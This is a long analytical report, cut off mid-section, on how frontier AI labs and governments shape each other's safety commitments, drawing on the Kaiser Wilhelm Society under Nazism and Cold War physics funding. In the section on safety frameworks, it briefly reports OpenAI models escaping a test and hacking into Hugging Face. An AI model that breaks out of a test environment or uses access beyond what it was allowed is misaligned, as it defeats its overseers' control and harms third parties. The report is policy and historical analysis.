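# How AI Labs and States Mobilize Each Other, and What Happens to Safety Commitments

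## The labs, the government bodies and the promises at issue

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments buy these models, test them, and restrict who abroad may obtain the chips that run them. The labs have made safety commitments, which are promises to limit what they build, what they release or what customers may do with their models. As labs and governments come to need each other, some of these commitments may weaken and others may gain force. The questions are which commitments change, why, and how much say the labs' own researchers keep over their work.

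The US military put that question to the labs directly in early 2026. The Department of War, the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025, demanded contracts that would let it use a model for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused to drop the company's bans on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then shut Anthropic out of defense work by declaring it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

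OpenAI signed an agreement and, two days after Amodei's refusal, posted *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which contains the phrase "all lawful purposes" along with some limits. In May the department named eight companies that had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The two labs were closer in their stated principles than this outcome suggests. OpenAI named the same two uses as red lines and added a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI relied on existing law and department policy, written into the contract, and on technical controls that it runs itself. So who wrote a promise, who can change it and who can enforce it matter as much as what the lab promised.

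### Which parts of government deal with the labs

The Department of War is the main military buyer discussed in this report. By the department's count, more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, in the platform's first five months. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the department's uses of Claude. A buyer this large can set terms or take its business elsewhere, and the department has said it is building its systems to avoid depending on any one vendor. It can also put pressure on a lab's other customers. The supply-chain-risk finding applies to companies' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, but not to their other uses of it, as Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

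Intelligence agencies are also customers, and some of them are part of the Department of War. One is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. OpenAI reported that its agreement does not cover the NSA or the department's other intelligence agencies, and that covering them would require a new agreement. A promise about "the Pentagon" may therefore exclude the offices where a ban on surveillance matters most.

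Testing institutes want access to models and offer findings in return. The best known is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, whose staff examine frontier models before release. Such institutes offer labs expertise and the credibility of an outside check, but they have no revenue to offer and no weapons program to staff.

Export and trade authorities decide what may cross borders. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers the controls on advanced chips. Labs are subject to these rules and also lobby to shape them. Anthropic has argued for strong chip controls, and Amodei wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He presented this as a voluntary choice in the national interest.

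The White House and the US states fall outside these headings. The White House's AI task force negotiates safety promises with the labs. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Clayton therefore oversees intelligence agencies that are customers of the labs while also leading talks on how outsiders should check the labs' models. Among the states, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

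### Three kinds of safety commitment

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Someone outside must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it and impose consequences. The safety commitments at issue here differ widely in how well they meet this test.

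A use restriction is a term in a policy or contract that forbids specific uses of a model. Anthropic's two prohibitions are the current example. Such a restriction matters most where it forbids something the law allows. Amodei gave the example that US agencies can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. In his view, a clause permitting all lawful uses would not prevent that.

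A lab usually writes its own use restrictions, and it can loosen them at any time if they are only policy. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers before the dispute began, according to the summary of the appeals court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Once a restriction is in a contract, the lab also needs the customer's consent to change it.

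Enforcement falls mostly to the lab. OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that screen how people use a model) and keeps engineers with security clearances involved in the work. The company wrote that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. That is a real power, but using it would mean losing a large customer. The people the restriction is meant to protect have much less power to enforce it. An American whose location data an agency has bought is not a party to the contract and would be unlikely to learn of a breach on a classified network. By Bovens's test, then, a use restriction in a military contract is weak on observation, and the only party likely to impose consequences is the lab, which would lose revenue by doing so.

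A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards must come before it trains or releases a more dangerous model. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. At that time, labs could choose how far to follow their frameworks. California changed this in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. According to the bill digest carried by the news organization CalMatters, the act requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework.

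The lab still decides what goes into its framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes a division of labor in which companies design their risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. As enacted, SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the law also creates civil penalties. The state attorney general can sue for them. So a lab may still set itself a low standard, but it now takes a legal risk if it doesn't follow the standard it publishes.

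How much this matters depends on what the law covers. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If California writes such standards, the labs will no longer be the only ones writing the rules they must follow.

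The remaining kind of commitment is a promise of openness to outsiders, such as letting others test a model, disclosing incidents or submitting to audits. The current example is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).) The companies accepted that each of them should have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check its safety controls and report the findings to an independent committee of its board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing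 their work.

The White House published the accord and the companies signed it, so both can claim it as theirs. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so any signatory could drop out without breaking a law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the result as formalized self-regulation, and Amodei, who signed, called it only "a start". The accord has a precedent in the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration collected from 15 AI companies in 2023, which Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

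An audit improves observation, and a board committee can demand explanations. But if a board ignores its auditor, the accord gives no outside body the authority to act. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to nuclear-style inspection, and judged voluntary lab commitments the weakest in design. He included them because they are what governs the most capable systems. He acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgment, but another analyst is unlikely to score the accord much higher on consequences.

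These categories sort promises by what they limit, and one document often contains several. SB 53 mandates frameworks, requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. The White House accord covers both internal controls during training and outside audits.

### Why government ties have no single effect on safety

Anthropic signed the accord, promising the administration outside audits, four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from defense work. The administration had excluded the company because it kept its use restrictions. Government ties therefore hurt safety in the case of the use restrictions but not in the case of the audits, though it is uncertain whether the audit promise will be enforced.

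This need not be a contradiction for the government. A use restriction limits the customer, which here is the state, while an audit limits the lab. The appeals court took seriously the department's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The accord's provision that models should not hack into systems in unintended ways also serves a military buyer, which has good reason to want software that stays under control. Governments would therefore probably push hardest against promises that bind them, and tolerate or even demand promises that bind only the company.

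That is a conjecture, and safety frameworks are the hard case for it because a framework binds the lab but can also delay a model that the military wants soon. Governments also differ in their approach. California has backed its demands with penalties, while the federal government has preferred signed agreements. The effect on a promise depends on which government body is dealing with the lab and what that body wants from it.

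Historians of science have studied relationships like these for decades. Their cases include the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, a network of German research institutes that served the Nazi state largely without orders, and American physics during the Cold War. They found that researchers often offered their skills to the state before anyone compelled them, in exchange for money, status and freedom to work. The comparison is about how institutions behave when a state has something they need, and does not equate the governments. It draws attention to what labs volunteer as well as what officials demand. For example, in the statement rejecting the Pentagon's all-lawful-uses clause, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "worked proactively" to bring its models to the military and the intelligence agencies, and that it had been the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks.

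## How the Kaiser Wilhelm Society served the Nazi state without being ordered to

In 1911 the German state, private industry and scientists founded the Kaiser Wilhelm Society to run research institutes outside the universities. Its researchers had excellent equipment and no teaching duties. Private donors paid for most of the first institutes, which studied subjects of interest to German industry. The state also contributed, which made the formally private Society partly public. By 1928 it had thirty institutes, and when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 it was the leading institution in German science, according to *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism* (Heim, Sachse and Walker, 2009).

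The institutes did the research, while a General Administration of about twenty people handled money, personnel policy and dealings with the government. The physicist Max Planck was the Society's president in 1933, and Friedrich Glum ran the administration. Ernst Telschow, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, replaced Glum in 1937.

The regime called bringing Germany's organizations into line "coordination", and Glum described the Society's own strategy as "self-coordination". Its leaders stressed that the Society was a private body. They went to some expense to get around certain requirements and followed others exactly. Planck said one had to act "like a tree in the wind", bending where there was no choice and standing upright again once the pressure fell, when the Society would return to the scientific freedom it had enjoyed before 1933.

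The pressure did fall. The Society faced threats of dissolution in the regime's first two years, but by the autumn of 1936 at the latest, when the regime had committed itself to rapid rearmament, it was treating the Society "like a raw egg", as the historian Hachtmann puts it in *Eine Erfolgsgeschichte?* ("A Success Story?", 2004). Yet the Society moved closer to the regime, and its administrators competed for a larger part in the regime's plans. Planck's tree may explain some of the Society's caution in 1933, but not its later conduct.

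### What historians mean by self-mobilization

For decades after the war, most accounts held that German science had stayed apolitical and that Hitler's regime had abused it (Walker, *Collaborative relations and irresponsible purity*, 2024). The concept of self-mobilization helped overturn that view. It means that scientists, physicians and engineers willingly offered their skills to the regime's central projects, the racial "purification" of the population and the conquest of "living space" in Europe, generally without having to be ordered. The historian of technology Karl-Heinz Ludwig used the concept in 1974, and Herbert Mehrtens, a historian of mathematics, developed it further in a 1994 essay. Historians now use the term routinely, according to Ash (*Modernism, modernity, and politics in the general history of science*, 2024).

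The process began in 1933, when most German academics quietly accepted the regime's dismissal of Jewish and some left-wing scientists from the civil service. Mehrtens called this acceptance the "fundamental compromise". Fritz Haber's Institute for Physical Chemistry suffered badly, while the Institute for Breeding Research lost no Jewish scientists because it had never hired any. The Society's leaders held a memorial for Haber in 1935 and protested weakly when the biochemist Carl Neuberg lost his post. But in Hachtmann's reading, Haber's shabby treatment angered Planck and others because he was a great scientist and patriot. They did not challenge antisemitism as a principle.

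Scientists also offered their help, and the Society had begun doing so long before 1933. In December 1933 Planck assured two ministers that its administrators had kept in touch with the defense ministry "in the most discreet way" throughout the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles restricted German military research. Two days later he told the defense minister that the Society wished to extend and intensify these relations.

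The army's own records support Planck's claim, though he had reason to exaggerate because he was also rebutting a charge that the Society had pacifist leanings. Six institutes had worked on army projects since 1926, and two more joined them in 1929. That year, the army's ordnance office noted approvingly that the institutes did much of this work without pay. An officer in civilian clothes delivered the payments they did receive. All of this happened before the Nazis took power, so no Nazi minister could have demanded it.

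Both sides then made concessions. Scientists revised their ideas of what their expertise was for. In the early 1940s, for example, mathematicians designed a degree for a new role, the "industrial mathematician", to show that their subject was practical. The regime often relaxed its political demands when it needed expert skills. It let the Society keep its organizational independence and even its name, which honored a deposed emperor.

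### Coercion, conversion and contract work

The threats of 1933 and 1934 were real, and they make it harder to judge whether what the Society offered in those years was voluntary. But they can't explain the army research of the 1920s or the growing cooperation after the threats had ended.

Scientists also did not have to adopt Nazi ideology to mobilize themselves. The movements for an "Aryan" physics, mathematics and chemistry played only a minor part in shaping the regime's science policy. Mehrtens thought that nationalism, hostility to Bolshevism and careerism all motivated scientists, but he treated motive as secondary. The Max-Planck-Institut für Eisenforschung describes similar motives in its history of its predecessor, an armaments institute, *The Kaiser-Wilhelm-Institut für Eisenforschung during the Nazi Era until 1943*. Most of the iron institute's scientists saw military work as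 a natural service to the fatherland and a chance to get more money.

Hachtmann argues that years of accommodating the regime changed people, and that what began as a tactic became conviction. In August 1933 Telschow noted that Herbert Backe, a Nazi agriculture official, belonged to the party's extreme wing. By 1944 Backe was food minister and a vice president of the Society, and Telschow was inviting him home for supper.

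Self-mobilization is hardest to distinguish from ordinary contract work, in which a customer sets a problem and pays for an answer. Kaiser Wilhelm institutes did a great deal of contract work. In self-mobilization, researchers look for ways to be useful that nobody has asked for and rearrange their own programs accordingly. Telling the two apart requires knowing who proposed each project, which a contract alone rarely shows.

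### The metals institute

*„Wehrhaftmachung“ und „Kriegswichtigkeit“* ("Military Preparedness and Importance to the War"; Maier 2002) traces the work of the Institute for Metals Research from the director's letters to the finished weapons. The institute had to close in Berlin in 1933 for lack of money. Plans to move it to Stuttgart dated from 1930, before the Nazis came to power. But Johannes Stark, a prominent Nazi who headed the national physics laboratory, opposed the move because he wanted the institute for himself.

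The Society's leaders answered Stark with a military argument. In December 1933 Planck wrote to the interior ministry that further delay would be irresponsible on military grounds. He added that Stuttgart's closeness to the aircraft makers of Friedrichshafen promised fruitful cooperation with the Air Ministry. In the spring of 1934 Glum told the education ministry in Württemberg, the state around Stuttgart, that the new laboratory would show the Führer how hard the Society was working on the metals shortage. Glum was trying to speed up a professorship for the institute's new director, Werner Köster, and he knew that a fervent admirer of Hitler ran the ministry.

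The new building opened on June 21, 1935. Hachtmann (2008) reproduces a photograph of Planck talking with the regional Nazi Party leader at the ceremony. By early September 1936, Köster reported that his staff were already working on domestic substitutes for imported metals and on ways to test machine-gun barrels and aircraft parts without damaging them. Later that month, the regime proclaimed its Four Year Plan, which sped up rearmament and aimed to make Germany less dependent on imports.

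The money came after the offers. The institute's official budget was 84,000 Reichsmarks in 1936, less than in 1929, but it rose to 418,400 two years later and 506,200 by 1942. The institute also received money outside its official accounts. At a board meeting in November 1938, an SS officer offered it money from fines paid by metal companies, which he preferred not to hand over to the treasury. The board welcomed the idea and agreed to keep the payments discreet.

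In early 1940 the institute was devoting half of its capacity to the Air Ministry. Köster, its director, had reported that the switch to war work was especially easy because the authorities had already classed most of his current projects as important to the war. Research that mainly served general knowledge was postponed. Just after the invasion of Poland, the air force's procurement chief had reserved all personnel decisions at aviation research institutes for himself. Köster's scientists seem to have escaped the draft as a result, but he no longer had the final say over his own staff.

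The scientists still took much of the initiative. For example, Erich Gebhardt, who worked at the institute, developed a zinc-aluminum alloy with only 2 percent copper, a metal Germany was short of. In April 1943 Köster presented it to the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the head of the navy, Karl Dönitz, as something close to a copper-free brass. The Air Ministry had financed the work, but Köster promoted the result, sending reports to the army, the navy, the munitions commission and industry. The Air Ministry promptly commissioned copper-free rings for aircraft cannon shells. In October 1944 the institute sold the navy the rights to a magnetic sensor for torpedo fuses for 100,000 Reichsmarks.

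After the war, German scientists often said that they had fooled gullible officials by labelling ordinary research "important to the war" to protect it and to keep colleagues from the front. Maier tested this claim by also tracing what became of the projects. He could not rely on the letters alone, because scientists gained by exaggerating their military value until 1945 and by playing it down afterwards. Aircraft makers used several thousand tons of one family of new alloys, and industry and the armed forces received several hundred of the institute's testing devices. France later put some of the institute's metallurgists to work in navy and air force laboratories, which it would probably not have done if they had only pretended to have useful expertise.

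Some of the evidence shows only what the research could have contributed to the war, such as the new ammunition rings, since Maier could not establish how much ammunition left the factories with them. One institute's work also doesn't show what the others did. Telschow counted 27 of the Society's 43 institutes as armaments or other special enterprises in January 1943. He had an interest in a high number, but even if the true number were much lower, a large part of the Society would still have been working for the war.

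### The anthropology institute

The Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics opened in Berlin in 1927. Eugen Fischer directed it until 1942, followed by Otmar von Verschuer until 1945. Its staff trained SS physicians and the judges of the hereditary courts, which ruled on forced sterilization. They also wrote expert opinions that directly affected the people involved in sterilization cases and ancestry investigations.

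The institute was connected to Auschwitz through Josef Mengele, a student and collaborator of Verschuer's, who studied twins imprisoned there. The Reich Research Council approved the work, and the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, paid for it. Researchers at the institute in Berlin helped plan it and examined organs from murdered prisoners. Ash also writes that Kaiser Wilhelm scientists acquired 200 blood samples from Auschwitz, hoping to develop a biological test for race.

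Verschuer later claimed he had known nothing about the murders. The biochemist Benno Müller-Hill, who uncovered much of this history in the 1980s, replied that the documents show Verschuer regarded Mengele as his collaborator. Verschuer was a professor of genetics in Münster until 1965.

Köster's metals institute went looking for customers, whereas the anthropologists used hereditary courts and camps that the state had created. Nobody forced them to do so. They gave racial policy the authority of science and in exchange got funding and access to people who had no power to refuse.

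### Did the Society resist or prosper?

In 1993 the historian Kristie Macrakis published *Surviving the Swastika*, the first full English-language history of the Society under Nazism. As Heim and colleagues quote her, she concluded that the Society responded with "accommodation and passive opposition". She acknowledged some complicity during the war, but pointed out that basic biological research had survived, that scientists shut out of the universities could find a place in the Society, and that it had come through Nazification more intact than the universities had.

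Historians in a later research program disagreed. The Max Planck Society, which succeeded the Kaiser Wilhelm Society after the war, had resisted critical study of its past for decades. In 1997 its president set up a commission under two respected historians, who had a research program investigate that past. The program's contributors found that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society had defended its independence as any institution would, but that this was not opposition. It had prospered and advanced its own agenda rather than merely surviving. They also called it an integral part of the system of domination that led to war and genocide. Their verdict is more credible because the Max Planck Society, which sponsored the research, had a reputation to protect and good reason to hope for a milder one.

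Much of the disagreement between the two readings is about money. Hachtmann found that the Society's official budget grew slowly until 1936, almost doubled by 1938, and reached three times its 1933 level by the middle of the war. The budget of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, which did less technical research, grew by only about a quarter over the same period. In 1942 the Society's budget rose by 37.6 percent while the Academy's fell by 17.3 percent. The Society also grew from 34 to 43 institutes during the war alone. Hachtmann warns that the two bodies are not strictly comparable and that late in the war a high priority rating mattered more than cash. He also estimates that, from the late 1930s, the Society's real income was at least a third above the official figures, so the growth was probably even steeper.

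A government can fund a reluctant institution generously, so growth alone does not prove enthusiasm. But the General Administration's files show Telschow cultivating party leaders, sending them finely bound yearbooks and encouraging institute directors to do the same kind of networking. Hachtmann searched extensively for signs that the administrators wanted to change course and found none before 1943 or 1944.

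The historians disagree partly because they asked different questions. Macrakis compared the Society with the universities and looked at what it had managed to protect. The later historians asked what it had contributed to the regime and studied its military, agricultural and racial research in detail. Both can be right, since an organization can stay relatively intact and keep control of its internal affairs while serving a government very well. Hachtmann notes that the Society's formal independence is no measure of how deeply it was tied to the regime.

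Some individuals fit Macrakis's picture better than the institution does. The aerodynamicist Ludwig Prandtl spoke up for politically unpopular people on several occasions, even to high officials. But he also wrote to a British colleague in 1938 that Hitler had made a million bitter enemies in Germany and eighty million loyal followers. The later reading is stronger for the Society as a whole. If the Society had passively opposed the regime, it should have left some trace of withholding help, but its administrators spent those years offering more.

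### The regime removed limits more than it gave orders

Heim and colleagues conclude that Nazi Germany differed from democratic states by loosening, suspending or abolishing ethical rules on an unprecedented scale. This allowed or encouraged researchers to do what they could not have done before, but the state did not force them to carry out criminal experiments. For leading scientists whose interests fitted the regime's goals, the remaining limits were mostly shortages of money and materials.

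The regime lifted restrictions on human experiments for certain groups, so it did not need to abolish every protection for research subjects. Once it had excluded someone from the "People's Community" or declared them an enemy, German biomedical researchers considered it legitimate to experiment on that person. The protection had depended on a legal and social status that the state could take away. Walker concludes from two decades of research that when moral boundaries loosened, there were scientists willing and able to take advantage. He does not say that all scientists were, and the experiments required only a few institutes with the right connections.

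Anyone who relies on safety rules has to watch for more than orders to do harm. There were few such orders in this case, so a search for them would have missed most of what happened. The warning signs were exemptions, new categories of people without protection, and officials who stopped asking questions. A rule also needs some support that doesn't depend on the authority that benefits from removing it. Researchers who refrain from something only because the law forbids it have no reason to refrain once the law changes.

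Amodei saw this weakness in a contract that permits all lawful uses, although the stakes and the government are very different. An institution's own promises are not necessarily safer. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society had considerable independence but rarely used it to uphold limits that the state had abandoned.

### Three tests

Calling something self-mobilization is easy with hindsight. Three questions make the claim easier to check, in this case or any other.

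Dated letters can often show whether the state or the Society moved first, but an offer made under threat proves little. The best evidence predates the threat, so the unpaid army work of the 1920s is stronger evidence than Planck's letters of December 1933. The question is harder to answer when one person worked for both sides. From July 1936 Telschow coordinated research for the government's raw materials staff while he was also a senior manager of the Society. When he wrote to Köster in September 1938 about the work that Köster's institute would have to do in a war, it is hard to say whether the state was giving an instruction or the Society was volunteering.

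A study of the Society's leadership alone would miss offers that came from within the institutes, and might blame the leaders for some they knew nothing about. The army usually dealt with the institutes directly, and the General Administration did not fully know what they were doing. In December 1933 the head of the iron institute declined to tell it about his institute's work because he had promised the military confidentiality.

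The Society's researchers gained funding, draft exemptions, scarce materials, influence and, in the worst cases, human subjects. A gain counts as evidence only if it depended on serving the state. The comparison with the Prussian Academy is imperfect but useful here, because both bodies operated under the same regime and the Society had much more to offer the military. It also matters who benefited, since a draft exemption could save the life of a junior researcher who might gain little from an institute's growth.

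*Could scientists refuse and bear the consequences?* If refusing meant prison or ruin, even an eager offer might have been self-protection. The Jewish scientists whom the regime expelled never faced this choice. The record contains few refusals by those who stayed, which could mean that they were willing or that they were afraid. The treatment of those who disappointed the regime in lesser ways therefore has to serve as evidence. The Academy got less money but carried on. The Society's weather institute in Danzig closed in 1936 after a local university rector judged that its director lacked the hardness for the "ethnic struggle" there. Losing an institute was a serious professional setback, but it was not prison or ruin.

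Refusing also became harder over time. Hachtmann compares the Society's position to a golden chain, and to a sunken road that its leaders could no longer have left by 1936 even if they had wanted to. By then its growth depended on rearmament, and during the war a scientist who gave up military work could have lost the exemption that kept him from the front. Any test of whether an institution could bear the consequences of refusing therefore has to specify a date. An institution may be free to decline at first, but a few years later its budget and staff may depend on the work.

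## Whether military money redirected American science in the Cold War

American physicists after 1945 had choices that scientists at the Kaiser Wilhelm Society had lost by the time of the war. No law required them to do military research, and a professor could turn down a Navy contract without risking prison or being sent to the front. If their field still shifted toward what the armed forces needed, fear is unlikely to be the main reason. Historians have debated since the 1980s whether this shift happened and who directed it.

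Before World War II, all research at American universities cost about $30 million a year. Soon after the war, Time magazine reported that the military was ready to spend $135 million to $175 million. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, wanted a civilian agency to support basic science, but a dispute over whether a scientific elite would control it delayed the National Science Foundation (NSF) until 1950. Hashimoto (1998), in *Science after 1940*, describes how the Office of Naval Research and other defense agencies funded research in the meantime. MIT's wartime radar laboratory, for example, became the Research Laboratory of Electronics, with $600,000 a year from the Navy and the Army.

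Research directors and department heads also approached the military for money themselves. Lee DuBridge, who had directed the radar laboratory, asked the Navy to continue its support because he thought the NSF "wholly unsuitable" for large projects. Historians of Nazi Germany would call this self-mobilization, though the state involved was very different.

### Forman's argument

The historian of physics Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military money changed the science. He began with funding figures, which Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, gives in a lecture. American funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before World War II. Defense agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, so their share rose even after the NSF opened.

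These figures count the Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency. That is reasonable because the commission, though nominally civilian, ran the nuclear weapons complex. But it means that spending on particle accelerators with no obvious military use is counted as military. Military agencies also funded nonmilitary research. Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's funding in the 1950s went to such research, mostly at universities.

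Forman's next premise was that the work shifted toward techniques and devices. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser, which amplify microwaves and light by drawing energy from excited atoms or molecules. The field's name also has a Navy connection. The Office of Naval Research asked Charles Townes, who had led the invention of the maser, to organize a conference on the technological uses of quantum resonances. Physics Today recounts that Townes's committee put "quantum electronics" in the title of the 1959 meeting. Forman also cited a comparison of atomic physics in America and Europe, and attributed the Americans' stronger interest in instruments to their weapons work.

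Forman then had to explain why physicists did not feel steered. He held that they had only "the illusion of autonomy" and that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had". Funding can steer a field without anyone lying or giving orders. If twenty physicists each propose the problem they find most interesting, and an agency funds the five proposals closest to its needs, each of the five works on their own idea, but the field has still moved toward what the agency needs. It will move further when those five train the next group of students.

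Some physicists noticed the change at the time. Keith Brueckner, a theorist who helped organize scientific advice for the Pentagon in the late 1950s, warned in lectures at Georgetown University that massive military support was drawing people away from fundamental problems, according to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023). He was working for a defense institute when he gave the lectures, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

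### Kevles's reply

In his 1990 reply to Forman, the historian Daniel Kevles rejected the idea that physics had been "distorted," since he saw no undistorted physics to compare it with. He granted that some subjects, such as particle physics, follow an internal logic toward a deeper understanding of nature. But he argued that many others have always drawn on their practical uses, as fluid mechanics has drawn on ships, airplanes and missiles.

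Kevles also disputed that the military simply used the physicists. *Cold war and hot physics* describes how civilian scientists became deeply engaged in advising the government on military technology. They gained access to the White House through a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 and helped speed up the missile program. Particle physics flourished under this arrangement, as did fields closer to weapons, such as microelectronics. Kevles called this a diversification of physics.

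Scientists' advice could lead to large military projects, such as the radar line across the Arctic. Physicists and engineers at a 1952 summer study recommended the line, and President Truman approved the prototype stations on the last day of that year. It eventually had more than 60 stations over 3,000 miles. But Holbrow (2006), in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*, writes that the government turned to "a small cadre of physicists" for such advice. Their influence is therefore weak evidence of how much bargaining power an ordinary professor with a Navy grant had.

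Stanford's two-mile-long electron accelerator supports Kevles's view better. Wang found in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* that the physicists who proposed it in 1957 asked for $78 million, plus $14 million a year in running costs, and offered little justification beyond the machine's value to particle physics. Officials supplied the Cold War reasons. President Eisenhower announced the project in 1959 to show that America was determined to excel in science after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the physicists behind the accelerator, was also a consultant to the White House committee that endorsed it. The physicists got the machine they had asked for, and it was not a military device.

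Forman's figures show that academic physicists depended on military money, and that by 1954 one who needed a grant had almost nowhere else to go. The figures don't show what physicists would have studied with other funding. Kevles shows that "distortion" is the wrong word if it means departure from a natural course. But a field can change direction without ever having had a natural one, and historians can look for the change by comparing countries, universities or decades. They cannot compare American physicists with a group unaffected by the war. Galison, in *Physics between War and Peace*, notes that no aspect of science funding remained unchanged.

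### A comparison of classrooms

Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020) tried a comparison of this kind. He thinks Forman's account is "dollar determinism" because it does not explain how a budget changes ideas. His example is quantum mechanics. In the 1930s, American instructors expected graduate students to discuss its philosophical puzzles, such as the observer's role in measurement. By the 1950s, most exams and textbooks asked only for calculations.

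Kaiser collected lecture notes and enrollment figures from graduate courses of the mid-1950s. Courses that still took the philosophy seriously averaged about 13 students and devoted about 13 percent of their material to it, while the more pragmatic courses averaged about 39 students and devoted under 3 percent. He found no correlation between a department's style of teaching and where its graduates got jobs. Britain and Canada had enrollment growth and textbooks similar to those in the United States, while in Western Europe, where classes had not grown, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections.

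The effect also reversed when enrollment collapsed around 1970. Kaiser and his assistants went through 6,261 homework problems in 33 American textbooks. About a tenth asked for a written answer while classes were growing, compared with almost half after the collapse. Kaiser warns against reading the classroom figures too precisely, but the reversal is hard to explain if the puzzles had simply gone out of date.

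This changes Forman's mechanism more than it refutes his conclusion. Classes were large partly because the government wanted more physicists. After Sputnik, Congress paid for thousands of graduate fellowships and restricted the aid to "defense" fields, which included science, mathematics and engineering. Quantum philosophy could therefore drop out of the exams without the military having any view on it. Berkeley's physics department refused to promote Roland Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory, because his research did not supply enough thesis topics for its many doctoral students.

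### MIT and Stanford

In *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), the historian of technology Stuart Leslie examined how military funding affected laboratories and courses at MIT and Stanford, which both grew rapidly on defense contracts. MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics led to a separate facility, Lincoln Laboratory, which developed a radar warning system. Topics related to weapons entered textbooks such as John Slater's *Microwave Electronics*, so even students who never worked on a military contract learned physics that such contracts had shaped.

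Leslie thought the full harm of military funding lay in "the lost opportunities to have done things differently", which nobody can measure. The historian of education Roger Geiger objected that MIT and Stanford were exceptional, and that the effect of military support depended on its purpose. A contract to run a weapons laboratory, for example, differs from Project THEMIS, through which the Pentagon distributed $94 million among 82 institutions between 1967 and 1971. Without defense money, Geiger argued, university research "would have remained a far smaller enterprise". He is probably right, but research could have grown and still moved in a direction its funders preferred. Leslie's evidence is strongest on how this happens in a university that organizes itself around one customer.

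### Paying for experts in reserve

Much military funding went to research with no foreseeable use in a weapon, which is hard to explain if the Pentagon was simply buying results. In *A Fragile Power* (1989), a study based largely on oceanographers, the sociologist Chandra Mukerji argued that the state supports scientists partly to keep a reserve of experts it can call on when needed. In her account, the research keeps up their skills, so officials can let the scientists choose their topics and still get the expertise they are paying for.

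Documents in Kaiser show that American officials thought this way about physicists. In 1950 Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, described scientific manpower as a war asset for the country to "stockpile" and "ration". In 1948 the commission had overruled its scientific advisers, who saw a need for only one new large accelerator, and built two to protect physicists' morale. A 1951 commission memo proposed basing the number of accelerators on the supply of physicists, with one machine for every five nuclear physicists able and eager to use them, because five made an effective team. By 1953, three-quarters of the physicists who had finished their doctorates with the commission's support were taking jobs with it.

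Mukerji's thesis helps reconcile Forman and Kevles, since researchers can choose their own problems and still serve the purpose the state pays them for. But the thesis is hard to disprove, because almost any grant to a capable scientist could count as maintaining a reserve. The best evidence is therefore a record of officials giving that as their reason for a grant.

### Four kinds of autonomy

A researcher's autonomy can include the power to choose problems, to publish, to control how others use the results, and to refuse the work or leave. Military funding affected these powers differently, and part of the disagreement comes from treating them as one thing.

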